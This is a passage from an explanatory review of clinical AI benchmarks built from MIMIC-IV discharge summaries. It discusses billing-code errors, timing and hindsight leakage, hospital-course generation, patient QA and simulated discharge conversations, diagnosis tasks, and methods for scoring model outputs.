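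Re-coding the summaries by hand would be expensive. Searle and colleagues estimated that two coders, spending five minutes on each summary, would need about 115 weeks and $316,000 to re-code the 52,726 summaries in MIMIC-III. At that rate, the MIMIC-IV summaries would take the same two coders 14 years and cost about $2 million. Kaur and colleagues' figures suggest that each summary would take longer than five minutes.

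### No time stamp

The *diagnoses_icd* table has no dates. Each code applies to the whole stay, and coders typically assign it at or after discharge. A code for kidney failure doesn't show whether the patient arrived with it or developed it during the stay. US hospitals record which diagnoses were present on admission when they bill Medicare, but MIMIC-IV doesn't include that field.

The timing of billing codes matters most for tools that make predictions. If a model predicts two days into a stay which patients will die, and its inputs include that stay's billing codes, those codes may include a cardiac arrest that happened on day six. In *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026), Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita left all diagnosis codes out of such a model because they couldn't verify that any were available at 48 hours. Codes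 from a patient's earlier stays are safer inputs if the hospital had finished coding those stays before the prediction.

Used as reference answers, the codes can support the question "did this patient have kidney failure at some point in this stay?" but not "when did it start?". For the second question a tester needs the dated creatinine results in the laboratory table. (The text of the summaries has its own problem with hindsight, since doctors write them when they already know the outcome.)

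### When the codes are enough

Billing codes are good for finding patients who have a condition. If the five-person team wants 200 summaries of patients with pneumonia, it can select stays with pneumonia codes and keep those where the doctor's list of discharge diagnoses also mentions pneumonia. Finding patients who don't have a condition is harder, because a missing code is weak evidence that the condition is absent. To build a comparison group without high blood pressure, the team should also search the text of the summaries.

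Codes are also adequate for comparing two versions of the same tool. Random errors in the answers lower both scores and make the difference between them harder to see, but they don't favour either version. Comparisons between different kinds of tool are less safe, because a model trained on MIMIC-IV has learned the Boston coders' habits as well as the medicine, and both raise its score. In Shing and colleagues' test, PLM-ICD scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on MIMIC-IV but 16 to 18 points lower on the four outpatient sets.

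A team that wants to tell a hospital that its tool misses one diagnosis in twenty can't get that number from the codes, which omit some conditions and include others that aren't in the summary. Clinicians have to read at least a sample of the summaries. As with the extracted tables, they can start with the cases where the tool and the codes disagree, but the sample should also include some where they agree, because both can miss the same condition.

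Language models can reduce how much clinicians have to read. In *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which asks questions about MIMIC patients, an ensemble of three models proposed the reference answers and clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians agreed with all 46 unanimous answers and with 18 of the 24 on which the models had split two to one. The clinicians also disagreed with one another most often on the split cases. A small team could use the same arrangement, with two clinicians reviewing every split case and a random sample of the rest. The sample is necessary because 46 correct answers out of 46 are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%.

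## How test tasks are built from discharge summaries

Coding benchmarks use billing codes, which hospital coders assigned for another purpose, as the answer key. Many other published tests on the discharge summaries take their answers from the summaries themselves. Each summary has headed sections, so a tester can hide one and check whether a tool can reconstruct it.

The tester chooses admissions, splits each summary at its headings, gives the tool some sections, and scores its output against others it hasn't seen. The invented pneumonia patient could supply several tests. The tester can hide the hospital course and have the tool write it, or hide everything doctors learned after she arrived and have the tool diagnose her pneumonia. The tester can also show the tool the whole summary and ask why her doctors stopped lisinopril, or have it explain the discharge plan to someone playing the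 patient.

The sections left visible matter as much as the hidden ones. With the hospital course removed, the discharge instructions still mention a lung infection and warn against taking lisinopril, so a tool could write a passable hospital course by rewording them. The five-person team must likewise decide whether its tool can see the Discharge Medications section when it writes a medicine list. If it can, it mostly has to copy. If it can't, it has to combine the medicines on admission with the changes mentioned in the hospital course, which may leave some out. Family doctors' copies will normally include the section, so leaving it visible is the fairer test of this tool.

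### Writing the hospital course

In a hospital, a tool that drafts the hospital course would read the progress notes, specialists' opinions, orders and results up to the day of discharge, and a doctor would correct and sign the draft. The MIMIC-IV versions of this task cover only the last part of the tool's work, because the tool receives the rest of a finished summary, in which a doctor has already picked out the important results and named the diagnoses.

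In *A Dataset and Benchmark for Hospital Course Summarization*, Aali, Van Veen and colleagues (2024) describe how they made MIMIC-IV-Ext-BHC. A program standardised the headings in each discharge summary, removed the hospital course and paired it with the remaining text, which is the input. This produced 270,033 pairs, of which the researchers checked 100 by hand. The input averages 2,267 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the hospital course 564. The input still contains the discharge diagnosis and discharge instructions.

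The researchers then compared five language models, mainly on summaries of up to 1,024 tokens, less than half the average length. On 70 of these, a version of Llama 2 that they had trained on 2,000 examples came closest to the doctors' texts on two of three automatic measures. For another 30, five clinicians rated texts by the doctor, Llama and GPT-4 without knowing the source of each. GPT-4 had been given one worked example and no further training, but all the ratings of its texts were 3 or higher on a five-point scale, compared with 47% of the ratings for Llama's texts and 40% for the doctors'.

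The doctors' texts were the reference answers, so models scored higher on the automatic measures for resembling texts that the clinicians rated poorly. The ratings may be unfair to the doctors, who knew the whole chart when they wrote. The raters had only the rest of the summary, so a true detail from a progress note could have looked invented. Also, three of the five raters were radiologists, who are not the usual readers of discharge summaries.

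The 2024 competition Discharge Me! had a similar task with more data for each patient. *Overview of the First Shared Task on Clinical Text Generation* (Xu, Chen et al., 2024) describes its dataset of 109,168 emergency visits, each with the patient's complaint, the emergency department's diagnosis codes, at least one radiology report and a discharge summary. Entrants had to generate the hospital course and discharge instructions sections of the summary. The organisers dropped cases where either section was shorter than ten words.

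Sixteen teams made 211 submissions. A program scored them on 250 hidden cases with eight measures, and averaged the results over the two sections and then over the measures. The winning team scored 0.332 and the organisers' baseline 0.126. Five of the eight measures count shared words or phrases, so the winning score doesn't mean that a third of the facts were right, and even a second doctor's accurate account of the same stay would score well below 1.

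The organisers assumed that a doctor writing the summary would already have the emergency department's diagnosis codes. They later acknowledged that the codes might not be final by then, and planned to remove them from future rounds. Another competing team, Liu, Nicolson and colleagues (2024), found in *e-Health CSIRO at "Discharge Me!" 2024* that giving the model the part of the summary before the target section worked well. For the hospital course, that part already includes the results a doctor considered pertinent, which a live tool would have to select itself.

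Other researchers now use the competition's data to test new models. *MEDIC* (2024), a set of medical tests for language models, uses about 2,500 cases sampled from the roughly 25,000 in the competition's two test sets. The competition's scores came from 250 cases, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

### Answering questions about a patient

A doctor who admits a patient with four previous stays might ask an AI tool what happened last time, follow up on the answer, and ask to see the passage it came from. Early tests covered only the first step. *EHRNoteQA* (2024) has 962 standalone questions about discharge summaries, in multiple-choice and free-text versions. GPT-4 graded the answers at a cost of about $40 per model, and the researchers compared its grades with human grades on 270 answers in each version.

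Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2026) built *EHRNote-ChatQA*, a test made up of whole conversations. They sampled 1,000 patients, 200 each with one, two, three, four and five discharge summaries. Three physicians and a nurse designed 80 templates for the question sequences that clinicians ask, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote questions about each patient using the templates as examples. Every question has one correct answer and four wrong ones. After each clinical question, a second question asks which sections of which summaries support the answer.

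One of 12 clinical experts then reviewed each patient's questions. The experts discarded 33 patients, leaving 967 patients and 16,072 questions, half of them about sources. They corrected 1.3% of the answers marked as right for clinical questions and 5.3% for source questions. Each patient had only one reviewer, so the remaining error rate is unknown.

The researchers ran 24 models on both tests. The table shows four of them.

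| Model | EHRNoteQA | Clinical questions | Source questions | Conversations with every answer and source right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.4% | 98.3% | 88.4% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.0% | 97.9% | 93.2% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 93.8% | 95.9% | 79.0% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 92.3% | 88.8% | 59.1% | 2.5% |

The older test no longer separates these models well. Qwen3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored slightly higher on it than Gemini 3 Flash, although the two are 34 points apart on the source questions. The average conversation has about eight clinical questions, so small error rates add up. GPT-5.4 got every clinical question right in 87.5% of conversations, but it also got every source right in only 38.5%. Wrong sources matter in a hospital because a doctor who can't find the supporting passage can't quickly check the answer.

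Accuracy on clinical questions was an average of 8.9 points lower for patients with five summaries than for patients with one. Extra medical training didn't reliably help. MedGemma 27B scored 88.1% on these questions, while Gemma 3 27B, a general model built from the same base, scored 89.9%.

The test covers reading several summaries and citing them. The researchers give the model all the patient's summaries at the start, whereas a live tool would first have to find the right documents in the record. One of the five options is always right, so the test doesn't check whether a model will say when the record doesn't contain the answer, as a live tool sometimes should. An older Gemini model wrote the questions, which may also partly explain Gemini 3 Flash's lead in citing sources.

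### Explaining the plan to the patient

Before a patient goes home, a nurse or doctor explains the discharge plan and checks that the patient understands it. MIMIC-IV has no recordings of these conversations, so Jang and colleagues simulated them in DischargeBench. They chose 20 patients from each of 16 diagnosis groups and used the summaries to write a profile of each patient. Llama 3.3 plays the patient, with an assigned personality, level of education, health literacy and memory for past illnesses. The tool under test explains the plan, and another model corrects the simulated patient if it breaks character.

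After the conversation, a judge model, Gemma 4, checks how many of the expected topics the tool covered. The researchers also ask the simulated patient six questions about the plan, after removing the medical details from its profile so that it can answer only from the conversation. GPT-5.5 scored highest on both understanding and topic coverage, with 0.70 on the latter. Its understanding score was 0.80 with neutral patients and 0.53 with distrustful ones.

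The tool loses some topic points because the checklist requires it to discuss the patient's procedures, even when the patient had only medicines. Topic scores are therefore higher for surgical patients. This flaw doesn't affect the understanding score.

Two emergency physicians talked to 48 of the simulated patients and judged them realistic in at least 91% of ratings on each criterion. But the benchmark covers only English-speaking patients and excludes those with psychiatric or cognitive conditions. A tool used with real patients would also have to handle people who are in pain, hard of hearing or distracted. Jang and colleagues describe the test as a screening step before trials with people, and they have not yet compared its scores with real discharge conversations.

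### Making a diagnosis

A live diagnostic tool would start with a new patient's complaint, suggest examinations and tests, and revise its diagnosis as results came in. MIMIC-CDM, which a team in Munich published in 2024, was an early attempt to test this process with MIMIC-IV. It contains the records of 2,400 patients with abdominal pain and one of four conditions: appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), diverticulitis or pancreatitis.

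The team searched the billing codes for these conditions and kept only patients whose discharge diagnosis listed one of them first. It removed anyone whose history already named the disease, and anyone without a recorded physical examination, laboratory test or abdominal scan. Radiologists often state the diagnosis in their conclusions, so the team used only the findings section of each imaging report. It replaced any remaining mentions of the diagnosis with the underscores MIMIC uses for redacted text.

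The team tested versions of Llama 2 because it understood PhysioNet's rules at the time to prohibit sending the data to GPT-4 and similar services. The three general-purpose models diagnosed 59% to 68% of patients correctly when they received all the evidence at once, and 46% to 55% when they had to request it themselves. Given full information on a subset of 80 patients, three junior doctors averaged 87.5% and an experienced one scored 92.5%.

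The models also made basic mistakes. Given a laboratory result and its normal range, Llama 2 Chat recognised only 26.5% of low results as low. Presenting the same evidence in a different order changed one model's accuracy in diagnosing pancreatitis by up to 18 points. The team concluded that the language models available at the time were not ready to make clinical decisions.

That conclusion applied to models that could read only about 2,400 words at a time. In 2026, Schwethelm and colleagues, some of whom had worked on MIMIC-CDM, repeated the full-information test with their extracted tables. Qwen3.6 35B scored 90.4%, and even Qwen3.5 2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, scored 82.0%.

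The researchers also built a larger test of 10,000 cases covering 19 conditions, including pneumonia, heart attack and blood clots in the lung, with 67 to 731 cases per condition. The models had to request the evidence, and the larger ones named the right condition in 82% to 88% of cases. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most accurate, at 87.9%, while Qwen3.5 2B reached 51.3%. The researchers gave every model a list of the 19 possible conditions, but patients in an emergency department may have a condition that isn't on any such list, or have two at once.

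### How a tool orders a test

The models in this benchmark have five tools, for reading the patient's record, examining the patient, and ordering laboratory tests, imaging, and other studies such as an electrocardiogram (ECG). A model starts with the patient's demographics and complaint on arrival. When it requests a specific item, such as a chest X-ray, a program looks it up among the results recorded during the real stay. The model must give a diagnosis after at most ten rounds of requests.

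For the invented pneumonia patient, the complaint would be fever and cough. A model might ask to examine her heart and lungs, and the program would return the finding of crackles at the base of her right lung. The model might then order a chest X-ray and receive the radiologist's findings. If the model ordered a troponin test, a blood test for heart damage, that her doctors hadn't ordered, the program would reply, "The lab cannot perform the troponin test for this patient".

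When a model requests a test that the discharge summary doesn't record, it is told that no result is available, whereas a real laboratory would have run the test. The reply can also be a clue. If the missing test is one for a heart attack, its absence suggests that the treating doctors never suspected one. A model that investigates a patient differently from her doctors will receive such replies more often, even if its approach is equally sound. To limit the problem, Schwethelm and colleagues selected patients with enough recorded evidence for a diagnosis, such as an ECG for a suspected heart attack. The score is therefore little evidence of what a model does when the decisive test is missing.

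Simulated tests are also instant, free and painless. The score doesn't penalise a model for ordering unnecessary scans or too few tests, although the limit on rounds discourages long searches. In pancreatitis, doctors need blood tests for inflammation, pancreatic enzymes and severity. Qwen3.6 with its reasoning mode on obtained at least one result of each kind in only 19.9% of pancreatitis cases, yet its overall accuracy was 82.6%. It could often name a disease without collecting the results that show how severe it is, so a hospital would want to see both figures.

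The benchmark tests whether a model can identify what to look for and interpret what it finds, but not whether it can decide which patient to see first or when to start treatment before the results are back.

### Scoring free text

Multiple-choice answers are easier to score than hospital courses and explanations, which researchers compare with a reference by counting shared words or by having clinicians or another AI model judge them.

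Counting words takes little compute and gives the same result every time. ROUGE and BLEU, the best-known measures, count the words and phrases that two texts share. Suppose the reference is "Lisinopril was stopped because of kidney injury." The output "Lisinopril was continued because of kidney injury" matches six of the seven words but gets the most important fact wrong. "We held her ACE inhibitor given AKI" matches none, though it is correct in a doctor's shorthand. Newer measures such as BERTScore use a language model to compare meanings, so they handle synonyms better, but they can still miss a single wrong word in a long text.

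An AI judge can identify the second tool as right. To test how far to trust such a judge, Jang and colleagues had physicians score some of the same material. They measured agreement between the two with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Question for the raters | Two physicians | AI judge and physician |
|---|---|---|
| Did the tool cover this topic? | 0.69 | 0.60 |
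| Did the simulated patient understand? | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Does the discharge note support this claim? | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Is this claim clinically appropriate? | 0.59 | 0.41 |

The judge agreed with the physicians less often than the physicians agreed with each other, and the gap was widest for the patient's understanding. The judge was more likely to call a safe claim harmful than to miss a harmful one. That is the better error for a screening test, but if the sample is typical, it makes the reported rates of unsafe advice too high. The physicians checked only 25 cases and 80 claims, so the figures are rough.

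Of the three, clinicians' ratings are the closest to what a hospital cares about, but clinicians are expensive and often disagree. In Aali and colleagues' study, the five raters' agreement was 0.47 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar scale for several raters. In DischargeBench, two physicians gave conversations similar marks overall but hardly agreed on which were better (rank correlation 0.21). Physicians answer narrower questions more reliably, such as whether a tool mentioned the antibiotic rather than whether its explanation deserves a 4 or a 5.

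To save clinicians' time, Discharge Me! used automatic measures to pick the six best teams. Six clinicians then rated those teams' texts for completeness, correctness and readability, with the full summary available. This process might eliminate a team with excellent but unusually worded summaries before clinicians saw its work.

Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by using multiple choice. Kim and colleagues had 23 models answer a sample of their questions in free text, with GPT-5.4 as judge. Models that did well in one format did well in the other, with a correlation of 0.95 on the clinical questions. That supports using multiple choice to rank models, though a model that picks the right option can still write a wrong answer when given no options.

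Testers should read some of the raw output, whatever method they use. Ministral 3 14B scored 64.0% on *EHRNoteQA*, apparently a poor result for a model of its size, but it had returned blank answers to 310 of the 962 questions and got about 94% of the others right. A developer could probably fix the blanks much more easily than a failure to understand the notes.

The five-person team can use exact matching for most of its lists. For wording that doesn't match, it can use an AI judge and have a clinician spot-check the results. If the team changes the judge, it should rescore the old outputs, because a difference between judges can be mistaken for progress.

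### Why a shared test set is useful

When two vendors test on their own hospitals' patients, the one with healthier patients may score better. Kim and colleagues ran 24 models on identical questions, so patient mix can't explain the differences in their scores. Another credentialed researcher can later run a new model on the same questions, or find a scoring mistake and recalculate all the results.

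Because the MIMIC-CDM cases remained available, Schwethelm and colleagues could show that newer models did not share the 2024 models' poor accuracy. Evidence from a private test at one hospital would have been much harder to update.

A large public dataset also contains enough patients with uncommon problems to test on. The diagnosis benchmark has 159 cases of aseptic meningitis and 67 of spontaneous bacterial peritonitis, an infection of the fluid that collects in the abdomen in severe liver disease. A small hospital might take years to see that many cases.

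Mistakes in these tests can't hurt anyone. In DischargeBench, MedGemma 4B had a wrong-instruction rate of 1.95%, about a hundred times that of GPT-5.5. Researchers could measure this by letting the weaker model finish hundreds of conversations, which an ethics board would probably not allow with real patients once the errors became apparent. They could also repeat each case five times to see how much the answers varied, and give the same patient a different personality.

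The five-person team can run a new version of its tool on the same thousand summaries overnight and see whether a change that fixed the medicine lists made the diagnoses worse. If the tool invents medicines that aren't in the summaries, the team will know before it asks a hospital for any live records.

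## Summaries are written after the diagnosis is known

In a diagnosis test, a model usually starts from what the patient reported on arrival. Test builders usually take that report from the discharge summary, which a doctor wrote days later, after learning the diagnosis. In an invented example, a 58-year-old man comes to the emergency department short of breath, and his doctors eventually find a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that has travelled to the lungs.

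| Time | What the live record contains |
|---|---|
| Hour 1 | Triage complaint: "shortness of breath". Heart rate 108, oxygen 93%. The doctor notes two days of breathlessness, a cough, and a sore calf that the patient blames on gardening. The doctor suspects pneumonia, or possibly heart failure, and orders antibiotics. |
| Hour 24 | The chest X-ray is clear, but a CT scan shows clots in both lungs. When the doctors ask again, the patient mentions pain on breathing in and a long flight nine days earlier. They stop the antibiotics and start heparin, a blood thinner. |
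| Discharge, day 4 | Diagnosis: pulmonary embolism. Prescription for apixaban, another blood thinner. |

The summary might retell his arrival like this.

```
History of Present Illness:
58M with two days of pleuritic chest pain and shortness of breath,
nine days after a long-haul flight. Also right calf pain. CT showed
bilateral pulmonary emboli. Started heparin, admitted to medicine.
```

Everything in this passage is true, and it is what his family doctor needs. But it omits the cough, the gardening, the suspected pneumonia and the antibiotics, and it opens with the flight and the "pleuritic" pain (pain on breathing in), neither of which was in the record at hour 1. A medical student could guess the diagnosis before reaching the CT result, though the doctor at hour 1 did not.

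In a test case, hindsight is information that exists only because the writer already knew the outcome. Presentation-time information is what staff documented when the patient arrived, before anyone knew the diagnosis. Schwethelm and colleagues warn that doctors choose in retrospect what to put in a summary, and may omit distracting observations, rival explanations and the uncertainty they felt during care. Clinical narratives also mix events from different times, as *Forecasting Clinical Risk from Textual Time Series* (2025) points out, so a model can use facts that were not yet available at the time it is supposed to make its prediction.

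### How the answer gets into the text

The most obvious way a summary can reveal the diagnosis is by naming it. Some benchmarks treat the part of a MIMIC-IV summary before the physical examination as the patient's history on arrival. Zhu and colleagues found a diagnosis term in 52% of these histories. Some of these terms are legitimate, because a patient with known cancer, for example, can tell the triage nurse about it.

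Treatments and procedures can also reveal the diagnosis. A patient on heparin probably has a clot, and a patient who had an endoscopic procedure on the bile duct probably had a blocked duct. Between 42% and 47% of the histories listed a procedure that doctors had performed. The problem extends beyond common emergencies. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2026 audit by Yang and colleagues, which found that language models infer rare diseases from treatments mentioned in retrospective narratives.

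The author's choice of symptoms is the hardest trace of the diagnosis to remove from a summary. A doctor who knows the patient had a clot will mention the sore calf and leave out the cough. The patient may have reported every symptom in the summary, so searching for a list of forbidden terms won't detect this selection.

Test builders mostly try to keep the name of the diagnosis out of the text. For DiagGym, the publicly available model that simulates test results, the developers had a language model rewrite each record as a short pre-hospital summary, with instructions not to imply a diagnosis. They then rejected any summary that stated the diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues repeated this with a local model and rejected 34.6% of the summaries. Of the summaries that passed, 46.9% still contained a diagnosis term.

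### The HindAudit comparison

Zhu and colleagues developed an audit method, HindAudit, to measure how much easier such text makes a diagnosis. They started with emergency and urgent admissions in MIMIC-IV, grouped the main billed diagnoses into broad categories and kept the 50 most frequent. They excluded injuries, mental disorders, transfers and admissions after a procedure, and kept one stay per patient, which left 27,489 cases.

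The main comparison used 1,053 test cases that had both an emergency triage record and a rewritten summary that had passed the filter. Four language models (three sizes of Qwen2.5, and Phi-4) ranked the 50 categories for each of four versions of every case. The arrival reconstruction contained the patient's sex, the triage record with its vital signs, and the allergies, past medical history and family history from the discharge summary. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

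| Text the model received | Correct | With diagnosis terms deleted | Replication on 1,091 other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and triage complaint only | 25.2% | 20.1% | 23.5% |
| Arrival reconstruction | 25.4% | 21.4% | 25.0% |
| Benchmark-style summary | 39.7% | 36.1% | 36.2% |
| Discharge history | 45.3% | 41.7% | 43.1% |

The models scored 14.2 points higher with the benchmark-style summary than with the arrival reconstruction, and 19.8 points higher with the discharge history. Deleting the diagnosis terms lowered every score by a few points but left the gaps almost the same, at 14.8 and 20.3 points.

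Zhu and colleagues then tested less troubling explanations for the gap. The summaries are narratives and the reconstruction is more like a form, so they had a model rewrite the reconstruction as a narrative. That added only 1.5 points, about a tenth of the gap. A word-counting classifier with no medical knowledge beyond its training cases also gained 14.9 points from the benchmark-style summary. Its most heavily weighted words included "melena" (black stools) for gastrointestinal bleeding and "flatus" for a blocked intestine.

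The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. With a differently worded prompt, it fell to 10.0 points for the summary and 7.1 for the discharge history. The summary helped most with conditions that doctors usually confirm by imaging or a procedure, such as intestinal obstruction (48 points), stroke caused by a blocked artery (34) and gastrointestinal bleeding (27). It didn't help with nausea or headache, where the triage complaint is practically the diagnosis. Each disease had only 10 to 31 cases, so the per-disease figures are rough.

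The researchers found the gap between language models' scores in an exploratory analysis, after all their earlier tests had failed. They had written down hypotheses and pass marks before each of those tests. One test, which concerned the summaries, compared how much probability two classifiers gave to the right diagnosis. It found no difference because the classifier that used the summaries, though right 13.4 points more often, was less confident in its answers.

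They therefore registered a replication on patients whom no language model had yet diagnosed, and required gaps of at least five points. The gaps were 11.1 points (95% confidence interval 8.9 to 13.2) and 18.1 points (15.8 to 20.3). The replication makes a chance result unlikely, but its patients came from the same hospital and selection process, so it doesn't show how large the gap would be elsewhere.

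### Why deleting the diagnosis doesn't help

*From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) helps explain why the gap remains without the names. Ling used 181 cases from public benchmarks unrelated to MIMIC and analyzed only those that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could diagnose from complete information. When the model had to request evidence one item at a time, it was right in 33.1% of cases after three requests. Ling also showed the model the completed case, without the diagnosis, and had it pick the most useful facts. A new instance of the model that received the top three facts was right in 73.5% of cases.

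Some of that difference arose because requests could fail or repeat earlier ones, so three requests produced only about two new facts. With equal numbers of facts, the gap was still 29.8 points. The choice of facts therefore gives away much of the diagnosis, even when nobody has named the disease. A clinician writing a discharge summary makes the same kind of choice, and also knows the diagnosis.

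Models' judgements can also change when they see later data about a patient. Matsuura and colleagues studied this in 2026, and Ling cites their work alongside psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 research on hindsight in people.

Replacing the diagnosis with a placeholder can make it easier to predict. When Zhu and colleagues put a placeholder over the diagnosis terms in the summaries, their word-counting classifier improved from 49.1% to 52.5%, while deleting the terms left it at 49.5%. This is probably because the number and position of the placeholders reveal how often the author named the disease, which differs between diseases. Whether the terms were replaced or deleted made little difference to the language models they checked.

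MIMIC-CDM, the abdominal pain benchmark, masks diagnosis names with the same underscores that MIMIC uses to hide dates and names. Most underscores in the text therefore don't mark a diagnosis, which would make the masks harder for a classifier to exploit as a cue. Even so, a tester who trains a model on such text should delete the diagnosis names instead of masking them.

### Models that order tests

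A model that can order tests may depend less on the opening text. Zhu and colleagues checked this with six models, from 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each read one version of a case, could request up to eight examinations, and received the real results. The models scored 30.7% on average with the arrival reconstruction, 37.9% with the benchmark-style summary and 43.2% with the discharge history. The arrival reconstruction trailed the other two by 7.2 and 12.5 points. These gaps are smaller than before, presumably because test results made up for some of what the arrival text lacked.

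The ranking was almost the same with every version. Qwen2.5 72B always came first and Llama 3.1 8B last, and only Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 32B swapped places. A hospital that only wants to know which of several very different models diagnoses best may therefore get the right order from a benchmark that contains hindsight. Zhu and colleagues did not test whether this holds for models of similar strength, which are what a buyer with a shortlist usually has to compare.

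Five of the six models also diagnosed the same cases without ordering tests, though Zhu and colleagues don't compare the two sets of results. With the arrival reconstruction, the five models' average score rose from 23.9% without tests to 29.1% with them. With the benchmark-style summary, it fell slightly, from 38.6% to 36.5%. The instructions differed between the two experiments, so this is only suggestive, but the summary seems to have already contained most of what the tests would have shown. A benchmark meant to measure how well a model investigates a patient may therefore mainly measure how well it reads the summary.

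### Simulated test results matter less

Benchmark builders have worried more about another possible leak, through simulated test results. If a model orders a test that the patient never had, some benchmarks use a second AI model to invent a plausible result. This simulator usually has the whole record, including the final diagnosis, and might produce results that point to that diagnosis.

Zhu and colleagues tested this by running five simulators with and without the diagnosis. A program trained only on real laboratory results then guessed the disease from the simulated ones. Giving the simulators the diagnosis made a difference of at most 1.4 points. The disease was never easier to guess from simulated results than from real ones.

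The type of simulator mattered much more. Models trained on hospital records, such as DiagGym, kept 70% to 84% of the diagnostic information in real results. General language models told to act as the laboratory kept only 16% to 62%, depending on the simulator and on the program that did the guessing.

This doesn't rule out problems with simulators. In an exploratory analysis of 175 patients with conditions usually diagnosed by blood and urine tests, such as kidney failure, a 32-billion-parameter model was right 4.0 percentage points more often when the simulator had the full record than when it had only the patient's complaint. The simulator may have been making patients too typical. With the full record, it changed 61% of unexpectedly normal results to the abnormal ones a textbook would predict, compared with 39% when it had only the complaint. The study covered only laboratory tests. Simulated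 scan reports are free text, so they would leave more room for hints about the diagnosis.

### Why the gap is an upper bound

Hindsight accounts for only part of the 14 to 20 points. In the invented case, the doctor could have asked about recent travel and looked at the calf at hour 1, and the arrival note would then have included those details. The summary alone doesn't show whether the patient mentioned the flight in the first ten minutes or on the second day.

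MIMIC-IV has no note that an emergency doctor wrote at arrival, so Zhu and colleagues could not separate the effect of hindsight from the effect of missing information. Their reconstruction has a few words of complaint where a real arrival note would have a paragraph of history, and it lacks the list of home medicines and the patient's social history. It therefore contains less than a live tool would read an hour or two into the visit, which widens the gap between the reconstruction and the discharge summary. For this reason, Zhu and colleagues call the gap an upper bound on the effect of hindsight.

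The reconstruction takes the past medical history from the discharge summary, which works in the opposite direction. A diagnosis term appears in 32% of the reconstructed texts. Most of these terms probably refer to old conditions, but a doctor may have added some during the stay. The bound is therefore not strict, but this is unlikely to change the overall result because the models did about as well when given only the patient's sex and complaint.

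The effect of hindsight on scores in this test could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 points. A hospital could narrow the range by running the same models on its own arrival notes and the matching discharge summaries. It could also include the leading commercial models, which Zhu and colleagues did not test.

### Cutting the summary short

The most common remedy is to keep only the sections of the summary that describe the patient before or at admission. Van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues (2021) did this with MIMIC-III in *Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration*. They kept the chief complaint, present illness, medical history, admission medicines, allergies, physical examination, family history and social history, and doctors approved this choice. The resulting 48,745 "admission notes" were about 400 words each.

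Other researchers have used the same method. *BRIDGE* (2025), a collection of clinical tests for language models, includes 1,000 of these MIMIC-III notes, and one of its tasks is to predict how long the patient will stay. *DeVisE* (2025) applies the method to 1,001 MIMIC-IV summaries to test predictions of death and length of stay in intensive care.

Cutting the summary removes the hospital course and the discharge diagnosis but leaves the history of present illness, the section most affected by hindsight. In the invented case, that section contains both the CT result and the heparin. Van Aken and colleagues also found notes with the patient's death explicitly recorded in the admission sections, and had to filter out those phrases before using a model to predict deaths.

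The physical examination also needs care because MIMIC-IV summaries often put the admission and discharge examinations under the same heading. The tables that Schwethelm and colleagues extracted give the time of each finding, so a tester can drop the later ones. When the researchers rebuilt the MIMIC-CDM cases this way, no model became less accurate, so the late findings had probably not helped the models much.

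The "discharge history" that Zhu and colleagues tested was roughly a cut-down summary, but it stopped before the physical examination and included the section on major procedures, which van Aken's recipe drops. Their 20-point gap may therefore be too large for text cut by the recipe. But the gap was still 14 points for the rewritten summaries, which were supposed to exclude all procedures in hospital.

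In *DistillNote*, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025) used the recipe on MIMIC-IV to avoid leakage. Using 64,734 notes, they trained three language models to predict which patients had heart failure. The models reached an AUROC of about 0.94. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, heart failure was one of the diagnoses that benefited most from benchmark-style text, with a gap of 32 points. That gap can't be subtracted from 0.94 because the tasks are different, but a hospital shouldn't expect 0.94 on notes its doctors write before they know the diagnosis.

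Oss Boll and colleagues mainly tested whether shorter, AI-written versions of the notes keep the information needed for a diagnosis. Models trained on the shortest versions had AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.92. Hindsight affects this comparison less because both the full and short notes contain it. It could still make the short versions look too good, since a few words that point to the diagnosis are easier to preserve than a vague and contradictory history.

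### Using time stamps

Researchers can build the test from MIMIC-IV's tables instead of the summaries, as most table entries have a timestamp. *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026) predicts death from the moment of admission and readmission from the moment of discharge, and gives the model only events available by then.

If a nurse draws blood at 6:00 and the laboratory files the result at 7:40, a tool running at 7:00 should not have the result. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) advises researchers to use the time at which the hospital's system stored an entry, because other time stamps often don't match when staff knew something. It also recommends that papers state when each kind of input became available.

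The same problem can be severe with untimed billing codes. Ramadan and colleagues predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of about 0.97 from a stay's own codes alone, because those codes include cardiac arrest and brain death. Of 92 published MIMIC models that predicted something about the current stay, 37 used codes from that same stay.

Tables can't be used to test a tool that reads notes, and even notes with reliable times can reveal the outcome. In *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which patients would go home the day after spine surgery, using data from 1,956 operations at one US hospital. They removed notes written after the prediction point, but the remaining notes included phrases like "anticipate discharge tomorrow", and the model relied on these phrases.

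A live tool would see these phrases too, so they are not hindsight. But a tool that only repeats the surgeon's plan doesn't help the surgeon. When Cho and colleagues masked the discharge words in the training notes, the model became more cautious and its probabilities more accurate, but it wasn't consistently better at distinguishing the two groups of patients.

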